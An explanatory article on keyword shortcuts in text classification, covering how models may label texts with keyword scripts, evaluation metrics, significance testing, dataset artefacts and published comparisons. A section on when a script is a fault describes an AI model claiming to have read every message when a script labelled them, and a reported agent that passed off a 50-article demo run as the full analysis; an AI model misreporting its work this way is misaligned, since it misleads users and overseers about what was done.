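# Keyword shortcuts in language-model classification: why they can score well and how to detect them

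## How a text gets its label: word rules, reading and scripts

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, as when an email program separates out spam, a librarian files a paper under a subject, or a company sorts customer messages by topic. In "Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment", a chapter of their language-processing textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe two older ways to build a classifier: a person writes rules by hand, or a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, have added another way. Someone gives the model a text and a list of categories and asks which one fits.

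The same models can also write code, and in many products they can run it. A model with a thousand texts to label can therefore either judge each text itself or write a short script that assigns labels by searching for telltale words. Either way, the user gets a column of labels that doesn't show which method produced it.

Suppose a company wants to know which of its 1,000 customer messages ask to cancel a subscription. People have marked 100 as "asks to cancel" and 900 as "other". Jurafsky and Martin call these human judgements, which a classifier has to match, gold labels. The labels depend on how someone chose to define a request to cancel, such as whether it includes asking how cancelling works or wanting money back for a single month. The University of Toronto's *Classifying and Clustering Text with an LLM* (large language model), a course page on labelling Reddit posts, reports that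 "related to the university" was a less reliable label than "positive" or "negative", because the class had made up the definition and other people could reasonably disagree with it.

### Three messages, three procedures

Here are three of the thousand messages, with the labels that three procedures would plausibly give them.

| Message | Gold label | Keyword rule (written by a person) | Direct reading (by a model) | Keyword script (written by a model) |
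|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please cancel my plan from 1 June." | asks to cancel | asks to cancel | asks to cancel | asks to cancel |
| "Please don't cancel my plan, I've updated my card." | other | asks to cancel (wrong) | other | asks to cancel (wrong) |
| "This is my last month with you. Please close everything on my side." | asks to cancel | other (wrong) | asks to cancel | other (wrong) |

The keyword rule is the oldest of these methods. An employee decides that any message containing "cancel", "refund" or "unsubscribe" asks to cancel, and that every other message doesn't. Ross (2025), in a university lecture on text classification, gives a similar rule that labels an email as spam if it contains "Viagra", "Sildenafil" or "Cialis". He notes that such rules are expensive to set up and maintain, and that a short word list misses a lot. A broader list can match texts it shouldn't. *amc* (2025),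 which describes a tool that sorts astronomy papers by telescope, uses a search for "COS", an instrument on the Hubble Space Telescope, that also matches "cosmic" and "cosine". The company's rule would likewise match a question about noise-cancelling headphones.

Negation is the standard example of how word rules fail, and there are partial fixes. Jurafsky and Martin describe one that adds the prefix NOT_ to every word between "not", "never" or "n't" and the next punctuation mark. "Don't cancel my plan" becomes "don't NOT_cancel NOT_my NOT_plan", so the word "cancel" no longer matches. They say this works quite well in practice for sentiment. It would fix the label of the second message in the table, but it would also make the rule miss "I can't get your site to cancel my plan", a cancellation request with "n't" before the keyword.

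In direct reading, the model receives the message as input and judges the label itself. The user can paste the messages into a chat, or write a program that sends them to the model one at a time (a per-item model call). *AI Tools III*, a university course session on coding agents, gives the example of a job title that students had earlier classified by keywords, "Research Economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City", which could be academic or government. The keyword classifier's answer depends on which word matches first, whereas a model can consider the role and the institution together. This is a reason to expect better labels from reading, but the model can still make mistakes. In the Toronto class, the model's first batch began with "true" and "false", switched to "1" and "0" partway down, and contained several labels that the class thought were wrong.

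A keyword script is a keyword rule that a language model wrote. For the company it might be as short as this:

```
pattern = r"cancel|refund|unsubscribe|terminate|close my account"

for message in messages:
    found = re.search(pattern, message, re.IGNORECASE)
    label = "asks to cancel" if found else "other"
```

The model's list is a little longer than the employee's, but it still misses "close everything on my side". The model made decisions only when it picked the five patterns, and it may have looked at twenty messages or none beforehand. A search function then labelled the messages.

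A script can also label messages by having a model read them. If the two lines inside the loop sent each message to a model and stored the answer, the file would look much the same at a glance, but the model would read all 1,000 messages. *AI Tools III* has its students build a script like this to replace their earlier keyword rules.

### Scoring the labels

Comparing a classifier's labels with the gold labels gives four counts. A true positive (TP) is a cancellation request that the classifier labelled "asks to cancel". A false positive (FP) is an "other" message that it labelled "asks to cancel", as the word rule does with "please don't cancel". A false negative (FN) is a cancellation request that it labelled "other", and a true negative (TN) is an "other" message that it labelled "other". The usual measures all come from these counts. In the table, N is the number of messages, and the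 last column gives the score of a useless classifier that answers "other" 1,000 times.

| Measure | Formula | Always "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined (0/0) |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0 |

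Precision is the share of flagged messages that ask to cancel, and recall is the share of cancellations that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. F1 doesn't count true negatives. Balanced accuracy averages the recall on the 100 cancellations and the recall on the 900 other messages, so both groups count equally.

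Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for chance. In its formula, p_o is the share of messages on which the two sets agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept its own proportions of the two labels but assigned them at random: p_e = [(TP + FP)(TP + FN) + (TN + FN)(TN + FP)] / N². *Metrics and scoring*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, describes kappa as a measure for comparing human annotators with each other, not a classifier with the truth, and gives 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement.

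Jurafsky and Martin advise against using accuracy as a measure when one category is rare because of results like the 0.90 in the first row. The same problem can arise in published figures. *Using LLMs in Data Journalism Can Be Trustworthy* (2026), published by Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), describes a news story for which a model picked out Elon Musk's posts about race. The reporter checked 400 posts by hand and found the model 93 percent accurate. Whether that is impressive depends on how many of the 400 were about race. If 28 were, a classifier that always answered "no" would also have scored 93 percent.

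mySociety's *Using LLMs to write text classification rules* (2025) reports how well a real keyword script performed. mySociety, a British civic-technology charity, wanted to tag parliamentary motions by subject. It first had a model label 2,000 motions. On half of them, it repeatedly applied the current rules, found every missing or incorrect label, and asked a model for a new or narrower rule, until no errors remained. This produced 1,500 regular expressions (search patterns like those in the script above) for eight categories. On the other 1,000 motions, the rules gave 230 correct labels, missed 73 and added 41 incorrect ones, for a precision of 0.85 (230/271), a recall of 0.76 (230/303) and an F1 of 0.80. Because the reference labels came from a model and not from people, these figures measure how well the rules imitate that model's labels, not how often the rules are right.

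None of the six formulas depends on how a label was produced, so two procedures that assign the same labels get the same scores.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The term "shortcut" was in use before language models ran code. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve the task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance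 when the researchers moved the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that researchers can't use scores to distinguish the three rules as long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

A language model that reads customer messages can have a shortcut of this sort. It processes every word of "please don't cancel my plan", but its weights (the numbers set during training) give "cancel" so much influence that it labels the message "asks to cancel".

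People also call a keyword script a shortcut. Its rule is stored in a file, not in the model's weights, and the message never needs to enter the model's input. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote that is closer to this case than their example of stars and moons. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats barely see colour. It turned out that they were navigating by the smell of the paint, not by sight.

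A model that reads each message but leans on the word "cancel" can give the same labels as a script that searches for "cancel". Both get the first message in the table right and the other two wrong. But they call for different remedies. Better instructions or a better model may help when the model leans on the word while reading. When a script assigns the labels, the model may be perfectly able to read the messages, and the thing to change is what it does with them. The script is also easier to inspect, because anyone who has the file can see the five patterns, while nobody can open a model's weights and find the rule written out. A claim to have read every message would be true only of the reading model. Unless otherwise specified, "shortcut" from here on means the program that replaces reading.

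### When a script is a fault

In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) deliberately ask models to write labelling programs. Their prompt requests a working Python function that labels, say, a YouTube comment as spam or not, and the models wrote programs that used regular expressions and keyword matching. One advantage is cost. For a dataset of 7,569 texts, they put the cost of asking GPT-4 about each text at over $1,200, and the cost of having it write ten programs at $0.70. People can also read, correct and rerun the programs.

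mySociety had similar reasons, plus a wish not to depend on an outside company's model, and it published the misses along with the hits. It also concluded that the method needs a good theory of why keywords should work for the category in question. *amc* mixes the two procedures: a keyword search comes first, a paper with no match gets the label "not_telescope" without any model seeing it, and for the rest only the relevant passages go forward. Some of those labels involve no reading, and anyone who opens the description can find out which.

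Problems start when the procedure that ran differs from the one requested or the one reported. Suppose the company's instruction was "read each message and decide". If the model writes the five-pattern script and says so, it has departed from the instruction, but the company knows and can send the work back. If it writes the script and returns the labels with a note that it reviewed all 1,000 messages, it has taken an undisclosed shortcut. The term applies when someone asked for reading and the results are presented as if reading had taken place, regardless of what the model intended or how well the labels score.

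Real requests are often vaguer than that. In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran ten sessions on 2,000 news articles with Claude Code, a tool in which a model writes and runs programs. In one session they asked how the news sources differed in their coverage priorities. The agent assumed a set of topics and counted hardcoded keywords for each, where the researchers would have expected a method that finds the topics in the texts. Nobody had told it to read the articles, so the keyword count broke no instruction. The researchers objected that the agent presented its method and results as definitive, without mentioning limits or alternatives. Another session shows a clearer mismatch between work and report, though it didn't concern keywords. The agent used the output of a demonstration run on 50 articles in place of the full analysis and declared the task complete. Ten sessions with a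 model from early 2025 can't establish how common these problems are now, but they show that an agent can misreport its work even when nobody has designed the task to make it do so.

To close that gap, a method statement would have to say whether the model received the text of each item. IRE asks for the dataset, the model, the definition of the category, the size of the hand-checked sample and the accuracy on it. A keyword script could meet all five requirements, because the model named could be the one that wrote the script and the accuracy would be real. The story about Musk's posts also says that the model received the text of each post, so a reader can tell that the labels came from reading.

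## Why a word rule can score higher than a model that reads

Suppose the company scores two sets of labels for its 1,000 messages, 100 of which are cancellation requests. A keyword rule finds 60 of the requests and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900 messages. A model that reads every message finds 95 of the requests but wrongly flags 72 of the other messages. The rule's accuracy is 95.1 percent and the model's is 92.3 percent, even though the rule misses 40 requests and the model misses 5.

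### Rare positives

Accuracy on a two-category task depends on three numbers. The share of positives, π, is 0.10 here, because 100 of the 1,000 messages ask to cancel. The true-positive rate, t, is another name for recall. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Out of N messages, πN are positives, and the classifier gets tπN of them right. The other (1 − π)N are negatives, and it gets (1 − f)(1 − π)N of those right. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

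accuracy = πt + (1 − π)(1 − f)

This is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.951 for the rule and 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.923 for the reader. The other measures lead to different conclusions on the same labels.

| | Keyword rule | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (t) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate (f) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| TP / FP / FN / TN | 60 / 9 / 40 / 891 | 95 / 72 / 5 / 828 |
| Accuracy | 95.1% | 92.3% |
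| Balanced accuracy | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| F1 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The model that reads the messages finds 35 more cancellations than the word rule but raises 63 more false alarms. Accuracy gives every message the same weight, so the rule is ahead by 28 messages, or 2.8 points. Balanced accuracy averages the percentage correct among the 100 cancellations and among the 900 other messages. The model gains 35 points on the first and loses 7 on the second, so its average is 14 points higher. The F1 scores are almost equal because the rule's higher precision makes up for its lower recall.

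Whether the rule or the reader is more accurate depends on how rare the positives are. The rule scores higher when 0.07 × (1 − π) is larger than 0.35 × π, which means when fewer than one message in six asks to cancel. If half of the messages did, and t and f stayed the same, the rule would score 79.5 percent and the reader 93.5 percent. Someone can check whether rarity explains a rule's lead by calculating t and f for each procedure and putting other values of π into the formula.

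*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar real case. It compares two judges (classifiers that decide whether a model's response breaks a safety rule) on 1,000 responses, 8.3 percent of which were violations. Judge A found 76 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the other responses. Judge B found 57 percent and wrongly flagged 8 percent. B scores higher on accuracy (90 percent against 85) and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81 percent against 75). The reversal can therefore happen without a word rule, whenever positives are rare and one classifier is more cautious about flagging than the other.

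Collot and colleagues think A is the better judge because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. If the true share of violations is x, a judge flags a share tx + f(1 − x), so any change in x is multiplied by t − f, called Youden's J. Suppose the company's cancellations rose from 10 to 20 percent of messages. The share flagged by the rule would rise from 6.9 to 12.8 percent, and the share flagged by the reader from 16.7 to 25.4 percent. The reader overstates the level both times, but its increase of 8.7 points is closer to the true 10 than the rule's 5.9.

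The rule could be the right choice for other purposes. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancellation and a false alarm, while balanced accuracy, with this mix of messages, gives a miss nine times the weight. If an employee phones every flagged customer, a wasted call probably costs less than a missed cancellation, and the company should prefer the model that reads. But 72 wrongful closures may well be worse than 40 delayed ones if software closes every flagged account automatically.

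### Whether the lead could be luck

Both procedures labelled the same messages, so the company can compare them message by message.

| | Reader right | Reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 879 | 72 |
| Rule wrong | 44 | 5 |

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 116 messages that exactly one procedure got right. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right on about half of these. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the test to compare two language models on Yiddish, notes that pairing the answers this way controls for each item's difficulty. An unusually confusing message is hard for both procedures, so it shouldn't count as evidence for either.

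The statistic is χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of messages that only one or only the other procedure got right. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version to compare answers in Chinese and English. For 44 and 72, the statistic is 28² / 116 = 6.76, with a p-value of about 0.009. If the procedures were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur in about 9 comparisons out of 1,000. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does, to correct for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. That lowers the statistic to 6.28 and raises p to about 0.012, which doesn't change the conclusion.

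With a sample of only 200 messages, the rule's lead would not be statistically significant. At the same rates, only the reader would be right on about 8.8 messages and only the rule on about 14.4, so the statistic would fall to about 1.35 (p about 0.25). For fewer than 25 disagreements, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model scores, replaces the approximation with exact coin-toss probabilities. With the counts rounded to whole numbers, 9 and 14, these give p = 0.40. A company that had hand-labelled only 200 messages would have no good reason to believe the rule's lead was real.

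A low p-value also doesn't show which procedure is better at finding cancellations. Suppose that 38 of the reader's 44 solo successes are cancellations, along with 3 of the rule's 72. On the 100 cancellations alone, the reader would be far ahead, and the same test would give χ² = 29.9. The p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the rule before seeing the scores. If the analyst tried fifty word lists on these 1,000 messages and kept the best one, part of its lead would come from the search, and measuring how much would require new messages.

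### Labels that follow particular words

Rarity explains why a cautious classifier can beat a bolder one, but not why a list of five patterns can be so precise. Sometimes the list is precise because people who want a thing use the word for it.

In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) tested six general-purpose models working from a prompt and three models trained on labelled incidents. The task was to sort descriptions of attacks from the Global Terrorism Database into nine types. On a sample of 2,000 incidents, the prompted model Gemini 3 Flash scored an F1 of 0.95 for bombings, within the trained models' range of 0.91 to 0.96. Meher attributes this to strong signals such as "bomb", "explosion" and "detonated". That is plausible, but Meher didn't test a keyword rule, and two small prompted models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma2, scored only 0.55 and 0.48 on the same category. If a list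 of those words did work, it could match the best models on bombings but could hardly beat them, because their scores are already close to the maximum.

Researchers knew long before language models that a rule using one feature can be nearly as accurate as a more complex model. *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) compared rules learned from a single attribute with C4, a leading program that builds decision trees from many attributes. The comparison used 16 datasets that were popular at the time. These were tables of attributes, such as how members of the US Congress voted on various bills, not texts. On 14 of the datasets, the one-attribute rules were on average 3.1 percentage points less accurate than C4. They were much less accurate on the other two, with 67.6 percent against 99.2 on chess endgames and 81.0 against 97.5 on soybean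 data.

The simple rules came close to the more complex methods but didn't win on any of the 16 datasets. Some of their high scores were also largely due to one category being much bigger than the others. In one dataset, 95.2 percent of the examples belonged to the largest category, so the rule's 97.2 percent was only 2 points better than always guessing that category. Holte proposed using the score of the best one-attribute rule as the benchmark for more complex methods, because the usual benchmark, always guessing the largest category, is often too easy to beat. For the company, that means testing how well a word list scores before paying for a model to read anything.

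*The development of Holte's 1R Classifier* (Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten, 1995) extends 1R to handle attributes that look irrelevant alone but matter in combination with others. Many words in customer messages are like this. For example, "don't" is almost no help in telling whether someone wants to cancel unless it comes before "cancel".

### Gold labels made from the words

A rule can also do well because the people who made the gold labels used the same words. Suppose an employee built the company's gold labels by searching for "cancel", reading the hits and marking everything else "other". The message that ends "Please close everything on my side" would then have the gold label "other". A model that read it correctly as a cancellation would be marked wrong, and a rule that searches for "cancel" would find every gold cancellation.

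*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding by Levy and Dagan from a related task. They found that a benchmark for inferring relations between phrases favoured methods that work on the same principle as the automatic tool used to build it. mySociety's evaluation had a mild form of this problem, because the reference labels for its keyword rules came from a model.

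Sometimes the text contains the label itself. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) studies how to predict which laws apply to a court case from a description of the facts. In two datasets, some descriptions included the correct answer. One mentioned sections 452, 302 and 34 of the Indian Penal Code, which were its gold labels. A search for section numbers would have got that case right without any legal reasoning. To remove this shortcut, the paper replaces every number in the descriptions with a fixed character.

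The best evidence for this cause is a record of how the texts were chosen and labelled. If no record exists, the company can have someone label a random sample of the messages that contain none of the keywords, without seeing the old labels. If a fair number are cancellations, the old labels were probably based on the keywords.

### Dataset artefacts

A dataset artefact is a feature that predicts the label but isn't part of what the label means. For example, the company's website might have a cancellation form that adds the line "Sent from form 7" to every message. A rule that looks for "form 7" would score very well until a website redesign removed that line.

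SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. In Task 13 of the 2026 edition, teams had to decide whether a person or a language model had written a piece of code. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, noticed that some of the machine-written samples began with a line containing only the name of the programming language, such as "python". They think the models were imitating how people format code when they post it online. About 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples had this marker. The team first submitted the answer "human" for every sample, then changed the answer to "machine" for those with the marker and submitted again. The change added 0.05 to their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two categories.

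That gain is measured against a classifier that always gives the same answer, not against a model that reads code, and it takes few correct detections to achieve. A classifier that never answers "machine" has an F1 of 0 for that category, so finding 5 percent of the machine-written samples without false alarms would raise that F1 to about 0.10 and the average F1 by about 0.05. The marker appears in at most about 2 percent of the machine-written training samples, so it was presumably more common in the data used for scoring.

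Yotkova and colleagues also tried three pretrained code models that turn a whole snippet into numbers for a classifier. Their macro-F1 scores were 95 to 98 out of 100 on the validation data, but only 25 to 49 on 1,000 test samples. The team mainly attributes the drop to the change of language, since 91.4 percent of the training snippets were in Python and the test set covered several other languages. A decision tree that used only the share of comment lines and the share of verbs in the comments scored 65.6 on the official test set, and 67.4 with the hand-made rules added. The models and the tree were tested on different samples, so the gap between their scores is only approximate. But the models' drop looks like the result of the kind of learned shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues describe.

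Gururangan and colleagues did the best-known study of artefacts in text. They examined SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. To build the datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got 67 percent of the labels right on SNLI and 52 to 54 percent on the two MultiNLI test sets. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35 percent.

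The crowd workers often wrote false hypotheses by adding a negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" predicted a contradiction. They wrote true ones by replacing details with general words like "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example of a true hypothesis in their instructions. Sentence length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) were neutral. No single word accounted for most of the correct guesses, though, because the most predictive words were fairly uncommon.

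Gururangan and colleagues tested whether leading models used the same clues by splitting the test questions into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, three such models scored 92 to 93 percent on the first group and 69 to 73 percent on the second. The researchers warned against deleting the easy questions, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would create a new artefact in which the word points to the other two answers. Some clues are also legitimate because they reflect valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

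Researchers then built harder datasets, and testing on part of the input became a standard check. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) found that hypothesis-only models did well on SNLI and MultiNLI but poorly on its own adversarially collected questions. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reported scores of 21 to 29 percent on the same check, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found artefacts in datasets whose sentences were written by a language model.

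Newer benchmarks for other tasks have similar leaks. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested a classifier that used six surface features on HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers. The classifier separated made-up answers from the others with an AUC of 0.973 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), largely because their lengths differed. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same artefact because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA.

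Another check is to remove the suspected feature and score again. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) applies this check to 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, a collection researchers use to test classifiers on 16 types of document. Most of the pages carry an identification code from the litigation. A classifier that received only features of these codes was right 69 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. Removing the codes lowered the score of one of the best models by 11 points. The company could do the same by deleting "Sent from form 7" from every message. It could also score both procedures on messages that arrived by some other route.

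### Conventions that the prompt leaves out

A reader can also score lower than the rule because it follows its instructions. For example, the company's labellers might have marked only explicit requests to cancel. They would have labelled "If this happens again I'm leaving" as "other", but a model prompted only to find customers who want to cancel would flag it. A message like that probably contains none of the five patterns, so the rule would label it correctly even though it doesn't encode the labellers' policy. If one extra sentence in the prompt removed 60 such errors from the reader's 72 false alarms, its accuracy would rise from 92.3 to 98.3 percent.

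Prompted models may score badly on a category when the prompt leaves out a convention that human coders follow, as in Meher's attack reports. The database has a category called "Unknown", which the prompt told the models to use for vague or unclear descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 scored F1s of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09 on it, while two of the trained models reached 0.65 and 0.61. According to Meher, coders use the category for whatever lacks the features of the other eight, and a model can't learn which cases they put there without seeing labelled ones. The paper's main text says the prompt included no examples, but the appendix prints five. None of the five is an "Unknown", so the prompted models had no example of that category either way.

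These trained models aren't word rules, so Meher's result shows that reading can put a model at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a keyword list would do better. A script that answered "Unknown" whenever it found no attack words might have outscored the prompted models, but nobody tested one.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, looked for this cause more systematically. They took 46 test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's own method, usually a trained classifier, with Jev, a model that answers questions about a text from instructions alone. Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and for 18 of these they attribute the gap mainly to a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's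 own group. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the gold labels. The annotators' category was wider than its name here, so the mismatch can go in either direction.

They also tested this explanation by adding sentences that spell out the conventions, which raised Jev's scores by 2.5 points on average (95 percent interval 0.9 to 4.4). That supports their account, but it's a small part of the 14.4 points they gained by optimising the questions in full. Either the sentences captured the conventions badly or much of the gap has other causes. The diagnoses are also somewhat uncertain, because a language model drafted them and the author who checked them agreed with it only moderately (kappa of 0.67).

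Leftover categories seem especially prone to this. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sending customer messages to the right department, a second model agreed with the gold labels on about 99 percent of the billing and technical messages but on only 92 percent of those labelled "other". Prompting may also make the problem more common. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that researchers had to define their categories when they instructed human experts, but can now skip this step by giving a model just the category's name.

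*Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes a test of whether a model follows a category's name or its definition, which keeps the definitions but swaps the names around or replaces them with meaningless ones. If the company renames "asks to cancel" to "category A" and the model's labels change a lot, the model was relying on its own idea of cancelling. A simpler check is to review the model's false alarms with the people who made the gold labels. If most of them are messages of one kind and the labellers can say why they excluded them, that reason belongs in the prompt.

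### Wrong gold labels

Gold labels can also be plain mistakes. Random mistakes don't favour either the rule or the model. If each gold label has the same probability e of being wrong, whatever the message, a classifier with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. The difference in accuracy between two classifiers is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, a true gap of 5 points would look like 4. Chance could still reverse a small gap in one sample.

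Real labelling errors tend not to be random. Larson and Leach checked all 400,000 tobacco documents against written definitions and found about 10.5 percent of the labels wrong, from 1.5 percent for résumés to 31.3 percent for letters. Yet the best published model has a reported accuracy of 98.8 percent. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, that model must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 9.3 percent of them. A classifier can only do that if the errors follow a pattern it can learn, or if it was trained on the same pages. The second explanation is a real possibility here, because 35.2 percent of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

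A labeller who skims for the word "cancel" would make systematic errors, and the rule would make the same ones. The rule leads by 28 messages. When the labellers missed a cancellation that the model flagged and the rule did not, correcting the label takes one correct answer from the rule and gives one to the model, so the lead shrinks by two. Fourteen such corrections, 1.4 percent of the gold labels, would tie the scores, and a fifteenth would put the model ahead.

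*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes the same point about systems that decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. When the leading systems score within a point of one another, the few percent of gold labels that are wrong start to determine their ranking. Correcting the labels raised the language models' scores in that study. On 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5.

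To find out whether this is happening, the company only needs to check the labels on the 116 messages, out of 1,000, where the rule and the reader disagree. Correcting a label where they agree changes both scores equally, so it can't affect which one scores higher. A person could relabel the 116 messages in an afternoon, without seeing the old labels or knowing which procedure gave which answer.

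## What published comparisons of simple methods and language models found

The company's keyword rule and its scores are invented, but researchers have run real comparisons between simple methods and language models, and the simple method wins some of them. Simple methods vary widely in how much they draw on labelled examples. An employee can write down "cancel", "refund" and "unsubscribe" without looking at a single labelled message, while a word-counting program trained on 33,000 labelled texts can learn how the labellers treated almost every common word. Most of the clear wins come from trained programs like this, so they don't show that an untrained word list would win too.

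### Rules that people wrote

*From nCoder to ChatGPT* (Zambrano, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared regular expressions with GPT-4 on speeches and press releases by the leaders of seven countries from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Human coders had marked each line for seven topics. The researchers wrote search patterns for each topic in nCoder, a tool for labelling research texts, and adjusted them on 100 of the human-coded lines until agreement with the human coders improved. They used the same 100 lines to adjust GPT-4's prompts, asking the model to explain each disagreement and rewriting the topic's definition. Then they tested both methods on 100 new lines. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each method and the human coders.

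| Topic | Regular expressions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, positive | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Medical, negative | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic, positive | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Economic, negative | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Social, positive | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Social, negative | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Political, positive | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The regular expressions score higher on four of the seven topics and on average, but nearly all of the average lead comes from the "social, negative" topic. Without that topic, their average is 0.51, compared with 0.50.

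The codebook defined that topic by examples such as racism, lockdowns and closed schools. GPT-4 also applied it to lines that mentioned only the health crisis, on the grounds that a crisis has social consequences, even after the researchers told it not to. It found 83 percent of the lines the human coders marked, but only 27 percent of the lines it flagged were correct. This looks like another case of unstated labelling conventions, except that stating the convention didn't help here.

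GPT-4 did best on "economic, positive", which the codebook defined concretely as anything about commerce, trade and the marketplace. Zambrano and colleagues also calculated Shaffer's rho, a statistic for judging whether agreement on a sample will hold for the whole dataset. Of the fourteen results, only GPT-4's on "economic, positive" met their standard.

On average, the regular expressions had higher precision than GPT-4 (0.79 against 0.52) but lower recall (0.60 against 0.80). For example, "vaccines" and "hospitals" were reliable signs of a positive medical line, but the patterns missed medical institutions and devices that hadn't appeared in the first 100 lines.

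People had fitted these rules to labelled lines. The rules' average kappa was 0.77 on those lines and 0.53 on new ones, whereas GPT-4's fell only from 0.54 to 0.46. A list written without any labelled lines would presumably have scored lower than 0.53. The test was also small, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT had such a short input limit that the researchers had to paste in the lines 25 at a time.

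Liu, Zambrano and colleagues, in *Qualitative Coding with GPT-4*, later tested a 2024 version of the model on educational data, including tutoring transcripts. It had the most trouble with the categories that people also struggled to agree on. Human disagreement doesn't explain the 2023 result very well, though, because the people who coded the leaders' speeches had agreed closely (average kappa 0.94).

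A comparison from September 2023 found the opposite trade-off. In *Applying computational approaches to energy discourse*, Kousa used both ChatGPT (with GPT-4) and Etuma, a commercial tool based on dictionaries and grammar rules, to pick out keywords from Finnish texts about electric-car subsidies and sort them into topics. Etuma found 85 percent of the keywords that Kousa had marked by hand in ten social-media posts and 81 percent in ten parliamentary speeches, while ChatGPT found 61 and 58 percent. ChatGPT was more precise, putting 96 percent of its keywords in a suitable topic, compared with 70 percent for Etuma.

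The size of the lists plausibly explains the reversal. The patterns for the leaders' speeches came from 100 lines, while Etuma's dictionary had grown over years of work on customer surveys and online comments. Word lists therefore can't be assumed to be precise or to have good recall.

Kousa's figures are hard to apply to the company's problem, though, because they count keywords rather than correctly labeled texts. Recall measures whether keywords were found and precision measures whether they were filed correctly, so the F1 scores (0.77 for Etuma and 0.75 for ChatGPT on the posts) combine two different tasks. Kousa was also the only judge of the results, and discloses being an adviser to Etuma and a member of its board.

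In one study, hand-written keywords clearly beat language models, but on very few examples. In *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions in Food-safety Regulations*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) fine-tuned several language models, training them further on labelled examples, to find the rules that matter to makers of food-monitoring software, such as those about temperature or labelling. Four concepts (colour, firmness, pathogens and water content) had ten or fewer examples each. BERT, a small language model often used for classification, had precision and recall below 5 percent on these concepts, and the GPT models did better but still poorly.

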